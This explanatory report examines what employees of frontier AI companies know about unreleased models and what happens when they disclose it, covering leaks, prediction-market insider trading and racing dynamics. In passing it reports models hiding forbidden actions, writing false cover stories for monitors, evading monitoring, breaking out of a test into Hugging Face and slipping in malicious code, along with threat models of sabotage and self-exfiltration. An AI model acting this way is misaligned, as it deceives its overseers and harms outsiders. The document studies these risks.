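# When employees of AI companies disclose what unreleased models can do

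## What employees know before a model is released

Frontier AI companies, the handful of firms that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually use a new model internally for weeks or months before customers can. During that time, their employees are almost the only people who know that the model exists, how it scores on tests, what it is like to work with, how the company built it and whether it has misbehaved. Capability information means any fact about what an AI model can do, how well it does it, or when it will exist. Companies treat most of it as confidential.

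Employees sometimes tell journalists, officials, independent testers or the public what an unreleased model can do. Whether they are allowed to depends on their contracts, the law where they work and who receives the information. The question matters more than it did a few years ago because companies now use unreleased models for serious work, especially building the next models, and may decide never to release a model at all.

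### From training run to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good example because its system card gives an unusually full account of the model's time inside the company. A system card is the public document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks.

A model first learns from a very large amount of text, and further training then shapes it into an assistant. At this stage, the people who know about the model are those who run the training and the managers who assign computers to it. They know that it exists, what went into it and roughly when it will be ready, and they may also have a fair idea of how good it will be. Anthropic wrote that early indications during training pointed to "very strong general capabilities".

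During training, engineers save and test copies of the model, which Anthropic calls snapshots and others call checkpoints. They also make a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards and never refuses requests, so testers see abilities that the finished product will refuse to show.

Formal testing involves more people. Anthropic runs automated tests, trials that measure how much a model helps a person with a dangerous task, and sessions in which outside experts try to make the model misbehave. Specialists write up the findings, colleagues comment, and a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decides how the results affect the company's view of its risks. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to external groups, including government organisations, so a few outsiders chosen by the company know about a model before release too.

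The number of people who know what a model can do rises sharply at internal deployment, when the company starts to use the model for real work. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to widespread internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. From then on, ordinary employees could learn about the model by giving it tasks.

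Employees often use a less polished and less restricted system than the one customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal models with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, such as being able to change experimental code or launch training runs. They point out that a company can accept this because it controls the environment and the users are its employees, not anonymous strangers. But early users also see the worst behaviour. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview occurred on earlier internal versions.

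Kwon and Casper reserve the term "internal deployment" for systems that only the developer can use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) also count models that customers can buy, provided the company uses them for sensitive jobs such as AI research or making training data. The wider definition is more useful because a model continues to shape its successors after it goes on sale.

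Release is the last stage, and a company can choose to skip it. Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work. The public could read the test results in April but could not use the model. On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to general users, with safeguards (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). By then, Anthropic's staff had been working with Mythos Preview for fifteen weeks.

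Not every employee knows about every project. OpenAI gives staff access only to the projects they are cleared for, a practice called "information tenting". While the company was building o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. An employee who speaks up may therefore be right about one project and know nothing about another. Employees also know little about rival companies beyond gossip. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck guesses that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outside researcher and the chief executive.

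### Five classes of capability information

Telling a friend that a model will be released in March is very different from explaining how to train it, so it helps to distinguish five classes of information that employees may have.

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and timing | That a model exists, is in training or will come out on some date | OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, according to Buck |
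| Measured results | Scores and other outcomes of tests | An unreleased model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a public test of software engineering |
| Informal impressions | What people think of the model after working with it | An engineer's opinion that the new model handles jobs the old one botched |
| Methods | How the company built or trained the model | OpenAI trained o1 by rewarding successful written-out reasoning, a technique it at first kept quiet |
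| Safety findings and incidents | Dangerous abilities, misbehaviour, failures of safeguards | Anthropic saw its models, on rare occasions, take forbidden actions and, more rarely still, seem to hide them |

Some figures that look like measurements are based on impressions. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average, a figure that Charnock and colleagues cite, but it rests on how people judged their own work. Employees' impressions of a new model may be weak evidence, but they matter more than they used to because the company itself may have little that is stronger. Mythos Preview did so well on many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests that those tests were no longer very informative, and the company relied in part on reports from internal users, which it called "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable".

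Different people also want different classes of information. Buck ranks knowledge of a company's safety work as most useful to an outsider trying to make AI safer, followed by detailed knowledge of capabilities, then algorithms and model design. A competitor would probably reverse that order. If so, some disclosures can help the public a good deal and rivals only a little, but the room for them is limited. Buck names a few technical secrets that did matter for safety, including the training method behind o1, and a detailed account of a safety failure can reveal how the company trained the model.

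### Five acts that people call leaking

Strictly speaking, a leak is the disclosure of confidential information without the company's permission. People use the word much more loosely, to mean at least five things.

A remark that the company has authorised is not a leak. Mills (2026) recounts in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years, using an unreleased research version of Claude. The audience learned a good deal about Anthropic's unreleased models, and the company was happy for them to.

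Suppose an engineer posts on social media that nobody is ready for what is coming this autumn. This hint reveals something about timing and perhaps gives an impression of the model's ability, but it contains no fact that a reader could check. The reader also cannot tell whether the company approved of the post, tolerated it or did not know about it.

In an anonymous tip, an employee tells a reporter something specific and the reporter withholds the employee's name. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources for the same article. If the information is confidential, such a tip is a leak in the full sense, and the public has to rely on the reporter's judgement of who is speaking and why.

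When an employee reports to a regulator, officials have a duty to look into the report and may keep it confidential. In some cases the report is a protected disclosure, which means the law forbids the employer to punish the employee for making it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects certain employees in this way.

The last case is a conversation with an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that tests a company's models or safety practices. One such nonprofit, METR, examined Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026 and interviewed roughly 15 employees, as Lorica (2026) describes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The company has agreed to such conversations in general, but it may not have agreed to the disclosure of every fact that comes up in them. The handling of sensitive information was in dispute when OpenAI dismissed three safety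 researchers that October, as Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

### Why release is a late moment to find out

One could argue that what employees know before release matters little, because the public loses nothing by first learning about a model on release day if the company has tested it by then.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, gives the standard answer. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because the danger falls mainly on the person who uses the product. A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, and can do so while it is still inside the company. METR gives three ways this could happen:

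1. Someone steals the model, or the secrets of how to build it, and puts it to dangerous use.
2. Employees misuse it for their own ends.
3. The model itself pursues goals that nobody intended. It might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers, and it might do so during training.

A test just before release comes too late for all three. A company can end misuse of a public model by withdrawing it, and internal misuse by switching the model off, but once the trained model exists as a file, somebody can steal it even if the company never runs it again.

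The third danger was largely a forecast when METR wrote this, but it is less so now. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company later put the number of compromised services at four, as Alspach (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*. The test did real damage to outsiders with no release involved, though this is still far from a model escaping for good. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR judged that AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small operations outside their developers' control but could not make those operations very hard to shut down. It expected that to change within months.

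Knowing what a model can do also helps people prepare for it. METR's example is image generation. People are less likely to be fooled by convincing photographs of events that never happened if they know a model can produce them. Once a model is released, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use produces no such signals. Internal use also shapes future products, since a company that builds its next model with its best current one is making decisions that no outsider can see.

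The best reply is that the wait for release is often short. Buck points out that competition pushes companies to release quickly, and Anthropic published test results for Mythos Preview about a month after internal use began. Still, in *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton calculates from a METR chart that the models most Anthropic employees could use from late February to late September 2026 were, on average, ahead of those the public could use. The wait also never ends if a model is never released, and Buck expects the lag to grow if one company gets far enough ahead of its rivals that it no longer needs to hurry.

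There is a strong case for somebody outside the company knowing early what a model can do, but METR's argument does not show that employees should tell everyone everything. Who should know, and in how much detail, are separate questions. METR compares the situation to finding a security flaw, which a responsible finder does not announce at once, and it grants that keeping a model's existence or abilities secret gives some protection. It asks companies to publish how they will decide to build larger models, how they will disclose dangerous abilities and how they will control the risks of internal use. It also asks for much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

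### What companies protect and what the public needs

Companies have legitimate reasons for silence. The most obvious is commercial: a company that has paid for a model wants to be the one that profits from it. Charnock and colleagues accept that details of how a company divides its computing power, or early word of a new training run, could reveal its strategy to competitors. Silence can also protect security, because a description of the safeguards around an internal model could help an attacker, or the model itself, get past them.

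Leaks can also harm candour, whose importance outsiders tend to underrate. Safety work depends on people reporting bad results frankly, and researchers who expect their doubts to appear in a newspaper will stop writing them down. OpenAI defended the October dismissals by saying it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". Chan reports that the dismissed researchers feared the firings themselves had discouraged open disagreement. Both could be right, because leaks can make colleagues guarded, and so can punishing people for what they share.

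Governments and the public need early disclosure mostly because it gives them time to prepare. Officials who first learn of a new ability on release day can't start preparing any sooner than the people who intend to abuse it. In other dangerous industries, regulators are involved earlier. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies send regulators their trial plans and results before and during testing. Anthropic acted on similar reasoning when it gave Mythos Preview to defenders first, but the company alone decided who would get that warning.

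This conflict remains even when the arrangement is cooperative. After its eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR could publish its main conclusions, including an estimate that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep out details that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had secured the right to disclose these removals. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but they cannot check most of the reasoning.

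## What outsiders gain from early news, and how far to trust it

News about an unreleased model helps an outsider only if it comes well before the official announcement and turns out to be true. The head start is probably modest. Buck estimated in 2026 that, for someone trying to make AI safer, working at a frontier AI company is about as informative as being able to see 2.5 months into the future. The accuracy of the news is harder to judge, because the public usually cannot identify the sources or see the tests they cite.

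### What inside access is worth

Buck reached the figure by imagining that an outside safety researcher could have either a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with the private information that comes with it, or a crystal ball that shows everything the researcher would know *n* months from now, rumours included. The job is better if the crystal ball looks one day ahead, but the crystal ball is better if it looks five years ahead. The value of inside access is the *n* at which the two are equally good.

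Buck arrived at the figure of 2.5 months by considering how much outsiders were missing about safety work, model capabilities and algorithms. Buck also asked AI company staff, and their median answer was similar. Buck did not calculate the figure, is not very sure of it, and would like somebody to do a proper survey.

The 2.5 months cover everything an employee learns, including the safety work that Buck ranks highest: how companies train models to behave well, what tends to go wrong, and how people inside react when it does. So a leak about one model's abilities is worth much less. But Buck's imaginary outsider is unusually well informed, since Buck constantly talks to company staff and hears the rumours. A legislator or a hospital's head of security knows much less to begin with and could learn more from the same leak.

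Buck gives three cases that concern capabilities alone. OpenAI finished pretraining (the long first stage of training) on GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and outsiders would have benefited from knowing during that time how big a step it was. The gap for o1 was about ten months, from November 2023, when OpenAI's Q* project already existed, to the model's release in September 2024. Anthropic published evaluation results for Claude Mythos about a month after deploying it internally.

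Buck thinks competition has shortened the gap, but those numbers don't show by how much because they cover different periods. The GPT-4 figure runs from the end of pretraining to release, while the Mythos figure starts later, when staff began using the model, and ends when test results were published. The Mythos gap was fifteen weeks if counted until the public could use a model of the same class, which is still shorter than seven months, but by much less.

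Employees can also misjudge what is coming. According to Buck, ChatGPT's success surprised even people who had worked on it, so a leak from them would probably not have prepared the public for it. The Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was much better than most people expected, including staff at American AI companies, so any warning would have had to come from DeepSeek's own employees.

Buck expects insiders' advantage to shrink for a while as competition speeds up releases, and then perhaps to grow a lot. If AI starts to speed up AI research, one company could get far enough ahead to keep its best model for its own researchers, and gossip might stop at the same time.

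Each month of foresight would also be more useful. If progress doubles in speed, 2.5 months bring as much change as five months used to, and an outsider who is that far behind may be working on problems that no longer matter. The public could object only after a company has made irreversible decisions.

### How far one report should move a reader

Suppose a rumour spreads that a company has an unreleased model that can do a month of an engineer's work unaided. A careful reader starts with a prior, the probability they give the claim before seeing any evidence for it. If about 20 in every 100 such rumours turn out to be true, the prior is 20%.

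Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and a journalist then reports it, citing an unnamed employee. How much this should change the reader's mind depends on how often such reports appear when a claim is true and how often they appear when it is false. If journalists report half of the true claims and a tenth of the false ones, then out of 100 such claims they will report 10 of the 20 true ones and 8 of the 80 false ones. Ten of those 18 reported claims are true, so the report raises the probability from 20% to about 56%.

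Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly when written in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The reader multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the ratio is 5, so the new odds are 5 to 4, a probability of about 56%.

If a second journalist finds another employee who knows the facts independently, the reader can multiply the odds by 5 again, which makes them 25 to 4, or about 86%. But if the second journalist spoke to the same employee as the first, the second report would have appeared whether or not that employee was right. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the probability stays at about 56%.

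Hype makes even the first report weaker evidence. Suppose excitement about AI leads journalists to report three in ten of the false claims they hear instead of one in ten. They now report 24 false claims along with the same 10 true ones. A true claim is only about 1.7 times as likely to be reported as a false one, so a report raises the probability that the claim is true to just under 30%. Even if the employee who spoke to the journalist is as honest as before, the reader has less reason to believe the report, because journalists now publish more false reports that look just like it.

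These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ratios. The hard part in practice is telling whether two reports are independent, and with AI rumours they often are not. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) describes how a typical rumour spreads on the social network X. It might start with "leo", an account with more than 34,000 followers and a good record on leaks. "Chubby", which has more than 130,000 followers, repeats it. A writer, investor or chief executive adds some speculation, and soon everyone seems to be saying the same thing. A reader who has seen the claim in ten places may still be relying on leo alone.

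In August 2026, an OpenAI employee's post about Codex, the company's coding tool, set off so much speculation about when OpenAI would release its next model, Astra, that some people tried to work out the date using numerology.

Companies add to the excitement themselves. According to Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in the spring of 2026 that an unreleased model code-named Spud would be better at solving "much harder problems". He may well have been right, but a company's president would probably praise the next model even if it were only a little better than the last, so the praise is weak evidence that it is much better.

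### The Axios report of 24 November 2026

The most prominent recent leak is harder to assess than the rumour in the example, because it contains several claims and the evidence for them differs. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and they made four main claims:

- Both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have released.
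- These models are difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.
- Many employees no longer believe that the models can be released safely. Some want to keep future models inside the companies, and some want to stop training new ones.
- Several employees think that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are, and some people with direct knowledge fear that executives will put profit first.

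Readers did not need anonymous sources for the first claim. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that on 8 September OpenAI itself disclosed that it had an unreleased model that was stronger than Astra and had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of hard questions in mathematics. OpenAI had released Astra only five days earlier. Anthropic had also used the Riemann proof to show off its unreleased research model.

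The claim about control matters most, and the article gives the least support for it. Mills reports no test results, failure rates or model names. "Difficult to contain" could describe a model that breaks out of its test environment one time in ten or one in a million, and the two would require very different responses.

Public evidence makes the claim plausible. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to create fake identities online and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra was also better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring. So a reader could reasonably have started by giving this claim a probability well above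 20%. However, none of this evidence comes from the models that Mills's sources described, and it doesn't show how much worse those models are.

The sources know what they and their colleagues believe, but worried employees have more reason to call a reporter than contented ones do. The two dozen sources are also a small share of the staff at two companies that employ thousands, so readers can't tell from the article whether "many" means a tenth of the researchers or most of them.

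Two dozen sources make it very unlikely that somebody invented the story or that one resentful employee is behind it, but they may not be two dozen independent pieces of evidence. People who work for the same two companies read the same internal documents and hear the same colleagues argue. If they are all relying on the same few test results, the reader should count the test results, not the people. Counting the people could make the reader far too confident. Even if each source is very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, treating 24 of them as independent multiplies the odds by about 80, enough to take a reader from 20% to 95%.

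Insiders have also raised alarms before. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that experts at several companies were warning of growing danger and that some were resigning. If such stories appear every few months regardless of what the models are like, another one should not change anyone's view much. The November article is more specific, since it concerns particular unreleased models and an ongoing argument about whether to release them.

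In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed the main points. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow more work on security. The delay is the most useful detail in either reply because delaying a training run costs money, unlike saying that one takes safety seriously. Still, a company that only wanted to look responsible would say the same things.

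The article is good evidence that several people close to the work are seriously worried, and some evidence that control problems get worse in the newest models. It does not support the stronger claim that the models can never be released, although Axios put "too powerful to ever release" in the headline. Some of Mills's sources thought the problem could be fixed.

### How earlier leaks turned out

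Readers can judge how far to trust a new leak partly by checking how accurate earlier ones proved. The record is short and somewhat messy, but leaks have been more reliable about whether something exists than about how good it is.

The Q* leak of November 2023 was right that OpenAI had something new. Buck treats Q* as the work that became o1, which was much better than earlier models in some areas. An outsider who took the rumour seriously had ten months' notice that a new kind of model was coming. But outsiders could not tell from the name alone how the method worked or when it would become a product, and Buck still counts o1 as a secret that OpenAI kept.

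The Mythos leak was much more informative, though no employee chose to make it. In late March 2026, a badly configured publishing system at Anthropic exposed internal files, including a draft announcement of the model. According to the draft, Mythos was larger than Anthropic's existing models, scored much higher on coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and was far ahead of every other model in cyber abilities. Big Technology reports that when Anthropic announced the model in April, it cited those abilities as its reason for limiting access to about 50 partners. The leaked draft was right on the main point, presumably because Anthropic had written it.

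Outsiders gained a few weeks at most, and they had to guess at what the draft left open. Some thought cost was holding back the release, since the draft described the model as very expensive to run. In its announcement, Anthropic stressed the danger instead.

Reports about the mood inside a company are harder to check. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had delayed Astra and that its researchers were worried after the Hugging Face break-in. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios there was "a lot of real concern internally" because the problem was more widespread than researchers had first thought. Shipper does not work at OpenAI, so his account was second-hand.

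On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and said it would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It released the model two days later. The people who reported concern had some basis for it, but anyone who concluded that OpenAI would hold Astra back for long was wrong.

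Some leaks pass on what a chief executive has just told the staff. Two people told The Information that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in a staff meeting that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners. This is about as reliable as an anonymous report can be, because the speaker was the person in charge and many people heard him. Plans can change before release, but the reporter does not need to judge whether the source understood a complicated test.

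Outsiders have done worse with disappointing news. The story that AI progress was "hitting a wall" has spread several times, but models have kept getting better. Meanwhile, outsiders were late to learn of a real disappointment. Companies had hoped for massive gains from training models by trial and error on tasks with many steps. Buck thinks OpenAI's staff knew long before outsiders that simply doing more of this would not be enough, and he would have liked to know then too.

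These cases don't show how often leaks turn out to be right. People remember Q* and Mythos because something came of them, and hardly anybody checks the rumours that came to nothing. A fair success rate would require a list of leaks, including the boring ones, written down before the outcomes were known.

### When employees bet on what they know

Inside knowledge can also reach the public through prediction markets, where people bet on future events. On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, a typical contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 40 cents, traders as a group consider the event about 40% likely. An employee who knows a model's release date can buy the right contract cheaply. The purchase pushes up the price, and anyone watching learns that somebody is confident.

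Some people think insider trading on prediction markets is a good thing. Gizmodo quotes a user who wrote of one suspicious bet, "You want insider trading!", arguing that the market had reflected the truth before it was public. The platforms have courted people with inside information as a source of "signal", according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Employers disagree, and the trading may be illegal. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that such trading is generally unlawful if it deceptively breaches a duty to the source of the information.

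OpenAI has dismissed at least one employee for insider trading on prediction markets. Fidji Simo, then the company's CEO of Applications, told staff that the person had used confidential information in connection with these markets, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or reveal the trades. WIRED also described 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, many of them tied to release dates, including those of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora.

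VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), Gizmodo and The Information report amounts for several bets on events at AI companies. No one has publicly proved that an employee used inside information to place any of these bets.

| Event | Money involved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's return to OpenAI after the board removed him in 2023 | More than $16,000 won | VCPost |
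| Launch of OpenAI's web browser | More than $309,000 staked from 13 new accounts | VCPost |
| Launch day of Google's Gemini 3.0, November 2025 | More than $150,000 won by the account "AlphaRaccoon" | Gizmodo |
| Release of a new OpenAI model by 13 December 2025 | More than $13,000 won by four accounts | The Information |

The largest case, which did not concern an AI model, led to criminal charges. In May 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer at Google, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo was AlphaRaccoon, risked about $2.75 million using confidential Google data and made about $1.2 million.

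The maximum sentences are 10 years for the first charge and 20 for each of the others. Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026) reports that Spagnuolo did not enter a plea at the first hearing and that the court set a $2.25 million bond. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, filed a parallel civil complaint about bets on Google's list of the year's most popular searches, according to the copy of its announcement at Mondo Visione. The Gemini bet does not appear in the prosecutors' announcement.

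These bets are not much use to members of the public who want to know what is coming. The contracts in the table are about dates and company events, and a correct date reveals nothing about what the model can do. The bets also give little warning, since the accounts that bet on OpenAI's December release did so over the week before it, compared with Buck's 2.5 months. An employee who intends to bet also has a reason to keep the information secret until after placing the bet, while the public would want it sooner.

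Prediction market prices are also hard to interpret. Dubach, in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, points out that unusually successful trading does not establish who traded or what they knew. Polymarket's records are public, so other traders can see a suspicious bet and copy it. A price that appears to combine the views of fifty people may come from one person with a tip and 49 imitators, which is the same problem as with a repeated rumour. Dubach also cites early research from the Federal Reserve that found useful forecasts in Kalshi's markets, so prices can be informative even though they don't show why people traded.

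Anyone can see the bets on a public prediction market, including people whom a worried employee would never choose to tell. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) examined 78,496 long-shot bets on Polymarket and identified 152 suspicious accounts in markets on military events. The Collective warns that if speculators can spot insiders' bets as they happen, so can foreign armies and intelligence agencies. It did not study AI markets, but a rival company or government could watch bets on a model's release in the same way.

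### Who acts on early news

Investors get such news quickly and often at third hand. On the morning of the November article, Polymarket summarised it on X, and the investment site 24/7 Wall St. passed the post on to its readers. Its article *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) warned that models held back for safety reasons earn no revenue, which could hurt chip suppliers and data centre builders. Its readers got a summary of a summary, without the companies' replies or the sources' disagreements.

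In October, 24/7 Wall St. told investors that traders saw a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, and that this was "far too high" to ignore (*Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, 2026). The price may have reflected inside knowledge or only traders' reading of public statements, and an investor who sold shares because of it could not have known which.

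Forecasters have a clearer use for inside facts, at least in principle. Buck gives the example of the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between model size and training data. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew these laws before Google's DeepMind published them, and knowing them would have helped outsiders predict AI progress. Rumours about a single model are less helpful. After the Mythos leak, the forecaster Peter Wildeford thought it was too early to update any forecasts, since AI was already moving very fast.

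Safety researchers could use early news to choose what to work on. Some company employees told Buck that inside information had moderately changed their view of the risk that models will pursue goals of their own, while others said it had made little difference. Buck thinks a well-connected outsider currently knows enough to make reasonable decisions, but that may change if companies keep their best models to themselves.

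Governments have the most power to act, but when the American government acted on particular models in 2026, companies had already announced or released them. The White House asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos further, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic had already announced the model and explained why it was dangerous. One of its staff had also told Axios that other companies would probably have similar models within six to 18 months, which gave officials and security teams a better idea of their deadline than the leaked draft had. Forlini (2026) reports in Fortune that in June the administration effectively forced two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market.

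It is hard to find a government decision that a leak alone changed. Officials may have acted on private tips, and a leak can make them more willing to listen when the announcement comes. But even prominent public warnings have limited effect when a government has other priorities. In September, while the companies' own leaders were calling for a slower race, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios. By then the administration was working on rules under which companies would submit advanced models to the government before release, so officials would no longer need to learn about a model from an anonymous employee in the press.

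## What harm disclosure can do: rivals, attackers and racing

Officials and security teams can act on early news about a model, but a rival company can use it to decide what to build and how quickly, and an attacker can use it to decide what to try. Disclosure can also do unintended harm, because companies that learn how close their competitors are may skimp on safety to stay ahead. The amount of harm depends on exactly what the employee discloses and how much rivals had already heard.

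### What rivals and attackers can use

The five classes of capability information differ a good deal in who can use them.

| Class | What a rival could do with it | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and timing | Bring forward its own launch or training run | Try to steal the model before release |
| Measured results | See how far behind it is, and in which skills | See which kinds of attack AI has made practical |
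| Informal impressions | Little, unless several people agree | Very little |
| Methods | Copy them and save months of research | Little, unless the attacker is a government with a lot of chips |
| Safety findings and incidents | Avoid the same failures, and sometimes guess at the training | Get past safeguards, or exploit flaws that nobody has fixed |

A rival would most want to learn the methods used to build a model. *Keeping up with the GPTs*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes three ways for a company with less computing power to keep pace: improve its algorithms and data faster than the leaders do, copy the leaders' innovations, or train on the output of the leaders' models. Leaked methods make copying easier. An employee who only describes a model does not give rivals the access they would need to train on its output.

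For an attacker, the level of detail in a disclosure matters more than its class. Knowing that a model sometimes hides its reasoning from its monitors doesn't help a criminal, but a criminal could immediately use the exact wording that gets a model past its safeguards or the location of an unfixed software flaw. *On closed-door AI safety research* is a forum post that mostly criticises companies for keeping safety work to themselves, but it makes exceptions for successful attacks on the safeguards of capable public models and for safety research that would also make models more powerful.

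The harm from disclosing test results is somewhere in between. An attacker who hears that an unreleased model can find flaws in web browsers can't use that model, but may try the same task with a weaker one that is already released.

### Why bare news can help a rival

A rival can gain from hearing that something works, even without hearing how. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. The hazard can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, or in a general idea. He also pointed out that merely demonstrating that something is possible sometimes makes it more likely that somebody else will manage it too.

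Suppose a company thinks a line of research has a 10% chance of working, would cost $50 million and would be worth $300 million if it succeeded. The expected payoff is $30 million, which is less than the cost, so the company doesn't pursue it. Then it hears that a competitor has made the idea work, and it raises its estimate of its own chance to 70%. The expected payoff is now $210 million, so the company starts the project, even though it has learned no technical details.

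Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which discussing an idea that is already public shows people where to look. Clumsy secrecy can do the same, since someone who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

For example, on 1 September 2026, OpenAI researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. In an account quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI said it was "inspired by these rumors", and by how well its own unreleased model was doing, to set that model to work on all the open problems. About 88 hours after the first AI agents started, they had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the announcement raised questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians.

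The rumour alone led OpenAI to spend about 130 billion tokens (the chunks of text that models produce) on one problem. This episode is stronger evidence for Bostrom's point than most historical analogies, but the problem was mathematical, and anyone with a good enough model could attempt it at once. A company that hears about a rival's new model still has to train its own, which takes months.

Bostrom (2017) later asked whether AI developers should be more open, and found that it depends on what they are open about. If everyone has the same algorithms and code, the race gets closer, and the leader loses the option of pausing. His example is a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can wait, but one with a month's lead would have to give up first place to do the same, perhaps to somebody less careful.

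He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good, provided it did not reveal too much else. He thought openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, but may also make the race worse, even if it reveals nothing that would help anyone design an AI. He based that last claim on a mathematical model he had helped write.

### A race in which knowledge raises the risk

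In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

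A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on enmity, ranging from 1 (as good as winning itself) with no enmity to 0 (as bad as a disaster) with full enmity.

Suppose two teams have full enmity, and each one's capability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each has an even chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01, and a win is worth *s*, so it gains 0.01 × *s*. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster, so it loses 0.01 × ½. The gain and loss are equal when *s* is ½. Both teams choose that level, and the probability of disaster is 50%.

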